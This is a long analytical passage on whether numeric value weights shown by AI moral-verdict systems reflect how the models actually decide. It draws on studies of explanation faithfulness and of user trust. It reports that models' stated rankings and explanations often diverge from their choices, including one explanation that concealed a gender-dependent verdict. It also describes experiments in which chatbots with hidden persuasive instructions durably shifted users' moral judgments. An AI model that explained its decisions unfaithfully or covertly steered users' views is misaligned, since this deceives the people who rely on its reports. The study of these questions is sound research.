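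A revealed ranking doesn't directly measure the real weights either. A model can choose the action that protects privacy for reasons unrelated to privacy, and the ranking depends on how the labeling model described each side. The dilemmas are also mostly about misconduct by AI systems, which is quite different from advice to a friend.

The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Allowing these answers in the abstract questions and leaving them out of the ranking raised the correlation for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

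The negative figures from 2025 may partly come from forcing models to rank values that they had no settled order for. In the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent, depending on the model. If the accurate answer is "depends", displaying a fixed weight for each value describes the model wrongly, even if the weights are carefully extracted.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and ran the dilemmas again. A few models' choices then matched the ranking modestly better, but many models got worse, and the Claude models consistently did. This is a serious problem for a chat interface that passes the user's slider settings to the model as text, because the model may repeat the settings correctly and still not follow them. Long lists seem to be harder to follow, since the researchers cite earlier work in which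 similar instructions improved alignment by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent with six.

Asking a model about values can also change its decision. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how often models kept their choice in an everyday dilemma once the prompt named the values behind each action. Larger models generally kept their choices more often. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how models explain themselves, cites studies in which asking for an explanation made models' answers less accurate. Asking for the weights before the verdict may therefore change the verdict. Asking for them afterwards avoids this, but the model can then fit the weights to the answer it has already given.

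### What a moral reasoning benchmark measures

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a benchmark that rewards models for stating weights. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about its 1,000 moral scenarios. They had instructions to credit a response that "assigns weights/importance/priority rules to the moral considerations" and explains why each one matters. A language model checks the text of each response against the criteria. A model can therefore earn full credit for stating its weights clearly even if they had no influence on the verdict.

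The scores give some reason for caution. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an open model, and researchers can read its full thinking trace, the reasoning it writes before answering. Its traces met 43.4 percent of the criteria about integrating considerations, while its final answers met 66.7 percent. The answers evidently contain weighing that the traces lack. This could be rationalization, but the answers were also about three times as long, and a model can weigh considerations without writing anything down.

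*MOREBENCH* includes two checks on whether the written reasoning matters. The first compares scores for traces with scores for final answers. Across models, the correlation was 0.21 before correcting for length and 0.47 after, and the corrected figure was not statistically significant at the usual level. Even a strong correlation would only mean that models with good traces also tend to write good answers.

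The second check is much better. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote arguments for each of the two actions, and the researchers replaced the model's own thinking with these arguments. An argument for the other action changed the model's choice 80.7 to 92.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. An argument for the action it had already chosen changed the choice only 1.3 to 9.6 percent of the time. The paper concludes that written reasoning is likely faithful in this setting.

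The experiment shows that models act on the reasoning they are given. But each argument was about 500 words long and made the case for one action, so a model could follow the argument's conclusion without using the weights. The inserted reasoning also wasn't the model's own. To test the weights, a researcher would have to change only the sentence in the model's own trace that ranks honesty above the friend's well-being, and see whether the verdict changed.

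### Checking a display by prediction

Anyone who can rerun a case can test a display without seeing the code:

1. Choose one change, either to a weight (honesty goes from 1 to 0.5) or to a fact (the friend has asked for an honest opinion).
2. Work out the new verdict from the display and write it down.
3. Run the changed case. With a chat model, start a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one.
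4. Compare the result with the prediction, then try other changes, including some that should make no difference.

For facts, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to mention an added fact if and only if that fact changed the decision, and it also trains models to meet this standard. The standard catches explanations that omit the deciding fact and explanations that cite a fact that made no difference. Chat models can also give different answers to the same question, and *From Plausible to Actionable* argues against treating a single run as definitive, so it makes sense to run the unchanged case several times too.

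A correct prediction means little if anyone could have made it. Many small changes leave a verdict as it was, so a person who always predicts "no change" will often be right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by measuring how much an explanation improves on predictions made without it:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

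If someone predicts 14 of 20 verdicts correctly without the weights and 17 of 20 with them, the gain is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5, which means they made half as many errors when they could see the weights.

Mayne and colleagues ran this check on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven data sets, including one of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Five other language models predicted each verdict with and without the explanation. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by between 11 and 36.5 percent. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

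That is evidence that some such explanations are informative, though most of the errors remained even for the best models. For the ten models whose rates the researchers list, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one car dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, so the four men died in both versions. A display based on that explanation would have shown a heavy weight on not intervening and nothing about gender.

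The choice of changes also matters. Mayne and colleagues criticize tests that vary only one thing at a time, because they miss how considerations combine. The invented model in the table shows why. When a friend would be hurt and hasn't asked for honesty, the model's score is +1. Removing only the hurt lowers the score by 1, and adding only the request for honesty lowers it by 2. A display with those two weights passes both single-change checks. If both facts change together, adding the weights gives a predicted score of -2, firmly against the lie, but the model's actual score is 0. Changes that are too large cause a different problem, because the prediction then depends on the model's assumptions about the new situation as well as its stated reasons.

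What a correct prediction shows depends on where the weights came from.

| Source of the weights | Correct prediction after changing a weight | Correct prediction after changing a fact |
|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | The software adds correctly | The user guessed how the network would rescore the case |
| A fitted surrogate | Nothing about the original model, if only the surrogate responds | The surrogate matches the original model near this case |
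| A chat model's own words | The model follows instructions about weights | The stated weights help predict the model near this case |

The last row is easy to misread. If a user tells a chat model to care less about honesty and the verdict changes as predicted, this shows that the model can be steered, but not that the weights it first reported produced its first verdict. Even many correct predictions can't prove that a model adds up weighted considerations, because other processes could give the same answers in the cases tried. They also can't show that the weights are the right ones.

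A wrong prediction also needs careful interpretation, because one new fact can legitimately change several scores. If the friend turns out to be seriously ill, both honesty and well-being may become more relevant. But when the change only swaps men and women, the user can object that the model reached different decisions in two cases that are alike under the stated principle, and a reviewer can rerun both.

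## What the numbers can and cannot measure

A weight can decide the verdict and still mean very little. Suppose a display shows honesty at 0.62, and the software does multiply by 0.62. The verdict goes against the lie at that weight and would favor it at 0.57, even though the difference between the two weights may not represent anything.

False precision means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence, or the quantity itself, allows. SafetyAnalyst's weight for benefits, 7.59 percent of a comparable harm, is a likely example, since fitting it to another 500 prompts would almost certainly have changed the last digit. More prompts would fix that, but they wouldn't help if a benefit has no exact weight against a harm.

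### How well the scores match human judgment

The user's weight multiplies two scores from the model, so errors in those scores end up in the verdict. Sorensen and colleagues checked the relevance scores by asking 18 people whether each of 700 values, rights and duties was relevant, then comparing the share who said yes with Kaleido's score. The correlations ran from 0.25 to 0.31 across five model sizes, and even the highest accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in those shares. The largest model had the lowest correlation and gave much more confident scores, and the researchers suspect this confidence was misplaced.

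The test may slightly understate Kaleido's accuracy. The items seem to have come from GPT-4's own lists, so most were presumably at least somewhat relevant, and correlations tend to shrink when items differ little in relevance. The scores might do well at separating values that matter to the lie, such as honesty, from irrelevant ones, such as economic well-being. But the sum also depends on the difference between a relevance of 0.6 and one of 0.9, and a correlation of 0.3 gives little reason to trust that difference.

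People agreed with the default model's valence labels (supports, opposes or either) 92 percent of the time, but they were not judging the size of the valence number. Their agreement is good evidence that honesty opposes the lie, but no evidence that its valence is -0.8 rather than -0.5. The number is the difference between two probabilities, so it measures how sure the model is that honesty opposes the lie, not how strongly honesty opposes it. A white lie and perjury could both score close to -1 because honesty clearly opposes both, even though perjury is a far worse breach.

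Newer validation studies mostly address easier questions. In *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward an organization's values, two people judged whether an assigned value was relevant to the main decision in each of 20 scenarios. They agreed on 75 percent of them. But one said yes to 17 scenarios and the other to 16, and two people who say yes that often would agree about 71 percent of the time by chance. Twenty scenarios are too few to settle whether the two shared a standard of relevance, but the result hardly suggests that they did.

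Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected far more data, 3,060 pairs of human and model ratings, and report that the model's ratings tracked the human ones. Their raters judged how strongly a written reply emphasized a value, not how much that value should count in a decision, which is probably harder to judge.

People seem to agree fairly well on whether a value is present in a text. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with annotators was about 0.62 on 240 examples. Picking the most prominent value is harder. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had two people choose the most prominent of ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. They agreed on 62.4 percent of the texts, and no score can match both readers on the rest.

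Another problem with asking a chat model for a number is that the answer depends on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five language models rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. The 16 scales they used differed in the number of points, whether they included negative numbers and whether they allowed decimals. Changing one of these features moved a score by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20 percent of texts in a different category, such as positive instead of neutral. A detailed rubric didn't reduce the effect.

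On a valence scale from -1 to +1, a tenth of the scale is 0.2. The size of the effect may not carry over to moral verdicts, since none of the three tasks was a moral judgment. Kaleido also computes its scores from word probabilities instead of asking for a rating. But *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) found a similar weakness in a moral questionnaire. Reversing the numbers on the answer scale could change a model's scores, and the researchers could not tell which version was closer to the model's actual profile, so they averaged the two.

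*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording the prompt caused moderate changes in how models rated their own values, but their choices between actions that stood for different values stayed highly stable. A model may therefore reliably favor honesty over kindness without giving a reliable figure for how much more it values honesty.

### How errors reach the verdict

In the example of the lie, these errors could change the sign of the total. Suppose every score is off by 0.1 in the direction that favors the lie. Honesty then has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of -0.7, the friend's well-being has 0.9 and +1.0, and trust has 0.5 and -0.4. The contributions are -0.56, +0.90 and -0.20, so the total rises from -0.30 to +0.14.

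| Change | Total | Honesty weight at which the verdict reverses |
|---|---|---|
| None | -0.30 | 0.58 |
| All six scores 0.1 toward approval | +0.14 | 1.25 |
| All six scores 0.1 toward disapproval | -0.76 | 0.16 |
| A near-duplicate of the friend's well-being added | +0.42 | 1.58 |

In the worst case, all six errors push the verdict the same way. If each score is instead off by 0.1 in a random direction, only three of the 64 possible combinations favor the lie, and a fourth gives an exact tie. With valence off by 0.2 and capped at +1, seven do. So random errors would usually leave the verdict unchanged, even in a case this close. But a model that had learned to excuse small social lies could easily err in one direction on all three considerations. The average in Jo and colleagues' study measures only the size of the shifts, so it can't rule this out.

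The last row of the table is more worrying because every score in it could be accurate. It only adds "the friend's happiness" to the list, with the same scores as the friend's well-being. This raises the total by 0.72, the same as deleting honesty would. Kaleido's check for duplicates might well catch two values this similar, but not a value and an overlapping duty, such as a duty to protect the friend's feelings.

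### What a weight is a weight of

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, have studied this kind of double counting for decades. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes under three objectives, which were spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were spelled out in more detail, and this happened with several ways of asking for the weights.

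*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the plausible explanation that people start by giving every item the same weight, then adjust too little. Software that gives every consideration a weight of 1 doesn't adjust at all, so splitting a consideration in two doubles its influence. A user who notices the copy can return the total to -0.30 by setting both well-being sliders to 0.5.

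Someone still has to decide what counts as a copy. Philosophers disagree about whether happiness and well-being are one concern or two. Trust and honesty also overlap, since damaging trust here is wrong partly because of the dishonesty. If a designer merged trust into honesty and left honesty's scores unchanged, the total would be zero. The default verdict against the lie therefore depends on how the designer divides up the list, and the weights on the screen don't show that choice.

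A statement such as "Rent matters twice as much as the commute" is usable only if we know how much the rents and commutes differ. If all the apartments cost within $20 of one another, rent should hardly affect the choice, but if they differ by $1,000, it should affect it a great deal. A common technique called swing weighting therefore fixes the ends of each scale first. A person then imagines an apartment that is worst on everything and picks the one attribute they would most want to move from worst to best. That change, or swing, gets the highest weight, and the person rates the other swings against it.

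People are not very good at taking an attribute's range into account when they weight it. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which subjects changed their weights less than the theory requires when the range changed. The bias was worse when people stated the ratios between weights directly than when the researchers worked out the weights by regression. People also set weights directly when they use a slider, so they may be prone to the larger bias there.

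Swing weighting would make sense for a moral verdict if the scales had ends that a user could picture. On the well-being scale, 0 might mean no difference to the friend and +1 might mean sparing the friend months of distress. If the designer later decided that +1 meant sparing the friend one awkward evening, the weight on well-being would have to fall, even though nobody's values had changed. Kaleido's valence scale instead runs from certainty that a value opposes an action to certainty that it supports it, so when a user sets the weight on honesty to 0.62, that weight doesn't refer to any defined change in honesty.

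Fixing the ends doesn't make the weight exact either. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) tested the procedure with 336 people, using a choice between apartments with three attributes. Each person compares pairs of options and says when they are equally good, and the weights are calculated from those answers. Building the pairs around the most important attribute gave different weights from building them around the least important one, and using both reduced the bias. Anyone can measure an apartment's rent and floor area, so weights on honesty and friendship are unlikely to be steadier than weights on apartment attributes, especially since people's moral judgments can change from one occasion to the next.

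### When exact weights don't matter

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for worrying less about exact weights. He argued in 1979 that simple sums with equal or even random weights often predict outcomes such as students' grades about as well as sums with carefully fitted weights. They also tended to beat expert judges. Someone still had to choose sensible predictors and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

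This works largely because good predictors tend to agree. Students with high test scores usually have good earlier grades too, so moving weight from one to the other hardly changes who ranks highest. The considerations in some moral cases also agree, including those for the plainly bad actions where Kaleido found nothing in support. Dawes's point may also help explain how a plain sum can match a fair share of human moral labels over thousands of cases.

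In a dilemma, the considerations conflict, so moving weight from honesty to the friend's well-being can decide the verdict. Dawes could also check his sums against what later happened to the students, but no later event shows whether the lie was right, so that verdict can only be compared with more human judgments. His argument is therefore a decent defense of Kaleido's default of 1 for everything, but it gives little support to sliders, because users gain little by changing weights when the exact values don't matter.

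### Values with no exact exchange rate

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between values, such as how much honesty makes up for a given loss of well-being. If no exact rate exists, better measurement won't help. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Sorensen and colleagues cite among the defenders of value pluralism, has developed one of the most influential accounts of how we can compare such values anyway.

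Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Suppose that neither of two very different artists, Mozart and Michelangelo, was more creative than the other. If they were equally creative, an artist slightly more creative than Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo too. Being slightly more creative than Mozart doesn't seem to guarantee that, so Chang concludes that the two are on a par rather than equal.

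The same could be true of the lie. Suppose that after careful thought, telling the truth seems neither better nor worse than lying. If the user then finds a slightly gentler way to tell the truth, it still may not seem better than lying. A weighted sum can't represent this, because its total is always above, below or exactly at zero, and if it is zero, even the smallest improvement breaks the tie.

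Other philosophers think that one option is better but people can't tell which, or that "better" is vague, with no sharp line between the cases. I don't expect a display to resolve that dispute, and it doesn't need to, because on any of these views a figure of 0.62 implies more knowledge than the user or the developer has.

The usual reply is that people trade values off anyway. Someone who lies to spare a friend has put kindness ahead of honesty, whether or not either has a unit of measurement. Writing down a rough number at least lets others criticize the trade-off. SafetyAnalyst supports this reply, since readers can ask why defamation outranks child harm only because Li and colleagues disclosed the weights.

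The reply is right about priorities but proves less about numbers. A person who tells the lie has shown only which side won, and with the scores above, any honesty weight below 0.58 fits that choice. A plain ranking would also have exposed the odd place of defamation, with no decimals at all. (Some philosophers object to adding up reasons in the first place, which is a separate complaint.)

Chang also thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so gain a reason to choose it. On that view, setting a slider is more like making a decision than reporting a measurement. That may suit someone deciding how to treat a friend, but it gives the user no grounds for saying that the developer's default was wrong.

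A system could also decline to pick a side. *MOREBENCH*'s instructions to its experts allow a response to end by explaining the trade-offs between several valid options, particularly when the AI is advising a person. A system that uses a weighted sum can decline only if the designer adds a range around zero in which it gives no verdict.

### Whether exact numbers win trust

There is some evidence that extra digits influence readers, which makes false precision more harmful. *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which volunteers judged other people's supposed answers to geography questions. Some answers were exact, such as 20.85 miles, and others were round, such as 21 miles. The volunteers took exact answers as a sign of confidence. *Cultivating credibility with probability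 words and numbers* adds that precision may suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted.

*Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* found the opposite with an online health calculator. More than 3,300 people saw an estimate of their risk, either as a whole number or with up to several decimal places. Whole numbers were the most believable, scoring 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.24 for one decimal place. This tiny difference suggests that extra digits don't reliably increase trust.

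Showing a range doesn't reliably lower trust either. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used an AI tool's estimates. It found no significant differences in trust between the designs, though the researchers had expected ranges to lower it. Readers do notice stated uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, they rated a number as more uncertain when the text included its uncertainty, in words or in figures.

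Labels may affect how people use a number less than designers hope. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people decided whether to rely on a model's answers about images, with a numerical quality score beside each explanation. Renaming the score as generic "AI confidence" made almost no difference to their accuracy or to how often they relied on wrong answers. If moral verdicts work the same way, carefully labeling 0.62 as only a rough priority won't do much to change how people use it. All of these tasks differ considerably from judging a moral verdict, though. A distance in miles, for example, has a true value, and a reader can eventually discover that an exact answer was wrong.

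### Displays that claim less

Rounding is the simplest remedy. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that readers of news stories with round numbers came closer to the exact values afterwards than readers who had seen the exact values. Rounding also removes some spurious differences. Weights of 0.62 and 0.57 both become 0.6, and the total for the lie is then -0.01. But the software still counts that total as a verdict against the lie, so rounding the weights is not enough.

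Kim and colleagues found that language models judged how strongly texts support or oppose a value more consistently when they ranked the texts against one another than when they rated them. The study used 10,000 texts for each value. When the models gave ratings from -10 to +10, they disagreed in 48 percent of cases on whether a text supported or opposed the value. Ranking reduced this to 29 percent and raised agreement with human labels on which of two texts came higher from 77.4 to 84.2 percent. However, the ranks apply to one value at a time. The researchers warn against comparing the resulting scores across values, which a weighted sum requires.

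Users can also rank the considerations. *Decomposition, interdependence and precision in multiattribute utility measurements* treats weights as uncertain and includes the case where only their order is known. In the example of the lie, if honesty ranks at least as high as the friend's well-being, no set of weights favors lying. If well-being comes first, then honesty, then trust, about 88 percent of the possible weightings favor lying, counting all of them as equally likely. The user can then argue about a familiar question, whether honesty matters more than the friend's well-being here.

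A range suits someone who can rank the values and roughly estimate their strength. If the weight on honesty is between 0.8 and 1.2, the total stays between -0.16 and -0.44, so the verdict holds. If the weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the total runs from +0.06 to -0.08, and the display should show that the range doesn't settle the case.

The display could also show the weight at which the verdict reverses. Users would then only have to judge whether honesty counts for more or less than 0.58 of its default, without choosing a number themselves. But this figure depends on the same doubtful scores, and errors of 0.1 in them can move it to 0.16 or 1.25, as the table shows. Printing "0.58" would therefore be falsely precise too. An accurate display would give the whole range and mark the lie as too close to call on these scores.

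## Whether visible weights help people understand a verdict and catch its errors

Marking the lie as too close to call helps only if users notice the display and use it well. That involves three abilities that are easily confused: predicting the system's verdicts, such as working out that the verdict on the lie reverses when honesty counts for half as much; relying on the system to the right degree; and noticing particular mistakes, such as a concern listed twice.

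Being able to predict a system's verdicts doesn't guarantee that a user will catch its errors. A user who knows that a system gives honesty almost no weight can predict every verdict correctly and still accept them all.

Trust calibration means relying on a system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Each piece of advice has four possible outcomes:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
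|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The user benefits from the system | The user throws away good advice |
| The advice is wrong | The user repeats the system's mistake | The user catches the mistake |

Someone who trusts the system more will follow more of its advice, both good and bad. If the system is usually right, this produces more correct decisions, even though the person is no better at spotting mistakes. A study that only counts correct decisions therefore can't show whether a display helped people judge the advice.

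### Apartment prices with visible weights

The classic test of visible weights used apartment prices, not moral verdicts, but its model was a weighted sum much like Kaleido's. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighborhood had sold for, with help from the model. The simpler version of the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000, while a longer version used eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were practically the same in every group, so any difference in behavior came from the display.

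In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then saw twelve new apartments. Participants who had a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting it. By my conversion from the paper's test statistics, this advantage accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in people's accuracy, which is substantial. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model. Kaleido also lists about eight considerations, and a full display of its formula would add a relevance and a valence score for each.

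Better prediction didn't lead people to rely on the model more appropriately. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to accept the model's figure than to adjust it, yet people who saw two weights stayed no closer to that figure than people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The group that saw the weights reported slightly more confidence in the model (a Cohen's d of 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the difference in confidence fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

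To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The simpler formula values it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 is for bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't, even though they had the information needed to spot the problem. The effect was small, explaining about 1 percent of the variation in the first experiment and 3 percent in the second. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no reliable difference to how far people departed from the model.

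Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. People who could see the weights had also just worked out the model's high figure themselves, which may have raised their own estimates.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew that a model existed, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Estimating first seems to have helped. But everyone did so, and the procedure also differed from the earlier experiments in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimating first.

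The fourth experiment gives better evidence about distraction. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again kept people closer to the bad prediction, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation. With the warning, visible weights made no significant difference, and people's estimates were better overall.

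The researchers could write that warning because they had invented the odd apartments. Software that produces moral verdicts could give some similar warnings, for example that two considerations on a list overlap. But it can't warn a user that the friend is seriously ill if nobody has told it.

### Following more advice, good and bad

These experiments are eight years old and used a simple price formula, so they may be a poor guide to how people deal with a fluent language model. A newer experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), found a different problem. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car. Some participants also saw two component verdicts, one based only on the photos and one only on the specifications. Others saw written explanations,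 and some saw both. The overall verdicts were right 75 percent of the time, according to three automotive experts.

The component verdicts are roughly like the "supports" and "opposes" labels under a moral verdict, but they carry no weights. The table shows how often people followed the advice in each group.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions overall |
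|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With component verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

People who could tell good advice from bad would follow good advice far more often than bad advice. The gap between those rates was 11.6 points for people who saw only the overall verdict and 12.8 points for people who saw everything, so the fuller display mostly made people agree with the AI more. Even with that display, they scored below the 75 percent they would have reached by always following the AI.

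Explanations led people to make significantly more correct decisions, without measurably reducing how often they rejected wrong advice. Component verdicts did not clearly improve decisions overall, and they lowered the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent.

People were more willing to follow the AI's advice when they saw that the component verdicts from the photos and the specifications agreed, but seeing them conflict didn't make people more careful. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

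Outside the experiment, agreement between independent sources is often a good reason to trust a conclusion, but the entries on a list of moral considerations may not be independent. If people react to duplicates such as Kaleido's "safety" and "right to safety" as they did to the cars, the double counting also makes the verdict more convincing.

Earlier research mostly fits this pattern. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it more. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Some of the work they cite is more encouraging. When an explanation contained inconsistencies, people relied less on wrong answers in particular. People also relied on a system more appropriately when they first gave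 an opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed their disagreements with the system. For the lie, this might mean asking users how much honesty matters in that situation before showing them the system's answer.

There is less evidence about moral advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five people. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70 percent of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 27 percent when it argued against. When it recommended pushing without an argument, 77 percent approved. Including an argument made no statistically significant difference, whether the advice was for or against pushing.

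If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 43 percent of people would have approved or disapproved depending on which argument they read. Unless the dilemma has no right answer, one recommendation was wrong, and giving reasons for it didn't help people notice. The reasons were in words, but a list of weights might prompt more scrutiny than a short argument for one side.

Whether people look at an AI's explanations or at the underlying evidence may also matter. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI also used its explanations somewhat more, while those who used the evidence relied on the AI less. These are correlations, and skeptical people may be more likely to look for evidence. In the case of the lie, much of the evidence is what the user already knows about the friend, and a display of weights doesn't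 direct attention to it.

### Learning whom to trust without an answer key

Participants in the apartment experiments could learn how good the model was because they saw real prices during practice. People can't learn how good a model's moral verdicts are in the same way, because nobody can provide the correct verdicts for ten practice cases about lying.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much such feedback matters. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, the researchers tested how far the students still went along with the assistant when it disagreed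 with them.

When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been right in the first four persuaded them 95 percent of the time in the fifth, compared with 61 percent for one that had been wrong in all four. In a separate experiment without feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent, so the earlier wrong answers made almost no difference to how often the assistant persuaded people.

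The fifth question in those experiments was one that the students felt unsure about, which made them easy to persuade. A third experiment, with 420 students, was tougher. It used a question that each student had answered correctly with great confidence, 95 percent on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned people at random to receive feedback or not. These are the results for students who had full conversations:

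| | Persuaded by an assistant with a perfect record | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be chance, but nothing suggests that people without feedback learned to distrust the bad assistant. Some other students saw only a one-line message stating the answer. Across all conditions, this message persuaded 17 percent, while conversation persuaded 42 percent. So arguments added a lot here, unlike in the footbridge study, perhaps because an argument about physics can seem to supply knowledge the listener lacks.

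People had some ability to resist falsehoods. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, when it disagreed with people on questions they felt sure about, it persuaded them 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent of the time if it was wrong. A user who knows the friend well may likewise reject a false claim about what would hurt the friend.

Jones and colleagues point out that some interpersonal matters never get a decisive answer. Someone who tells the lie may later find out that it hurt the friend. That helps them check the system's prediction about the friend's well-being, but it doesn't settle whether honesty should have counted for more. Using the system for longer could therefore make a user better at judging its facts but not its weights.

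### When advice changes the user's own standard

A user who can't check a moral verdict against a known answer will probably compare it with their own sense of right and wrong, which can change during the conversation.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

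| Chatbot's aim | People compared | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People's judgments shifted by more than a point when they became stricter and by about half a point when they became more lenient, and neither change had faded two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report large effects right after the conversation (Cohen's d from 0.735 to 1.576). The largest effect at two weeks is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the results, so the changes in scale points are more reliable.

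The size of the lasting effect is hard to estimate because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same act again. To account for this drift, the researchers compared the persuasion rounds with neutral rounds that had started on the same side of the scale. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had still moved more in the persuasion rounds. But high ratings from the neutral rounds also fell over the next two weeks, so some of the lasting leniency may be ordinary drift. The neutral conversations also weren't about the acts, so five minutes of thinking about an act might have changed some ratings without any persuasion.

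Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. The researchers conclude from this that people were unaware of the influence, but the evidence is indirect. The phrase "moral values" in the title is also broader than what the study measured. Participants rated particular acts, and someone might judge the manager's conduct differently without caring any less about fairness. Their views on punishment changed little and inconsistently.

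Even so, the immediate shifts can make it harder for users to catch a bad verdict. Suppose a user first thinks the lie is clearly wrong, and a chatbot talks them into a milder view. The default weight for honesty may then seem too high to them. They might sincerely object to it, even though they are judging it partly by a standard that came from the chatbot. If the verdict matches the chatbot's view, the user will tend to see no error.

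A list of weights puts much less pressure on users than a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and it may not have this effect. A change of mind also isn't always bad, since the advice may have raised something the user had overlooked. How long the new view lasts doesn't show whether the change was good, because the effect of a misleading argument can last as long as that of a good one.

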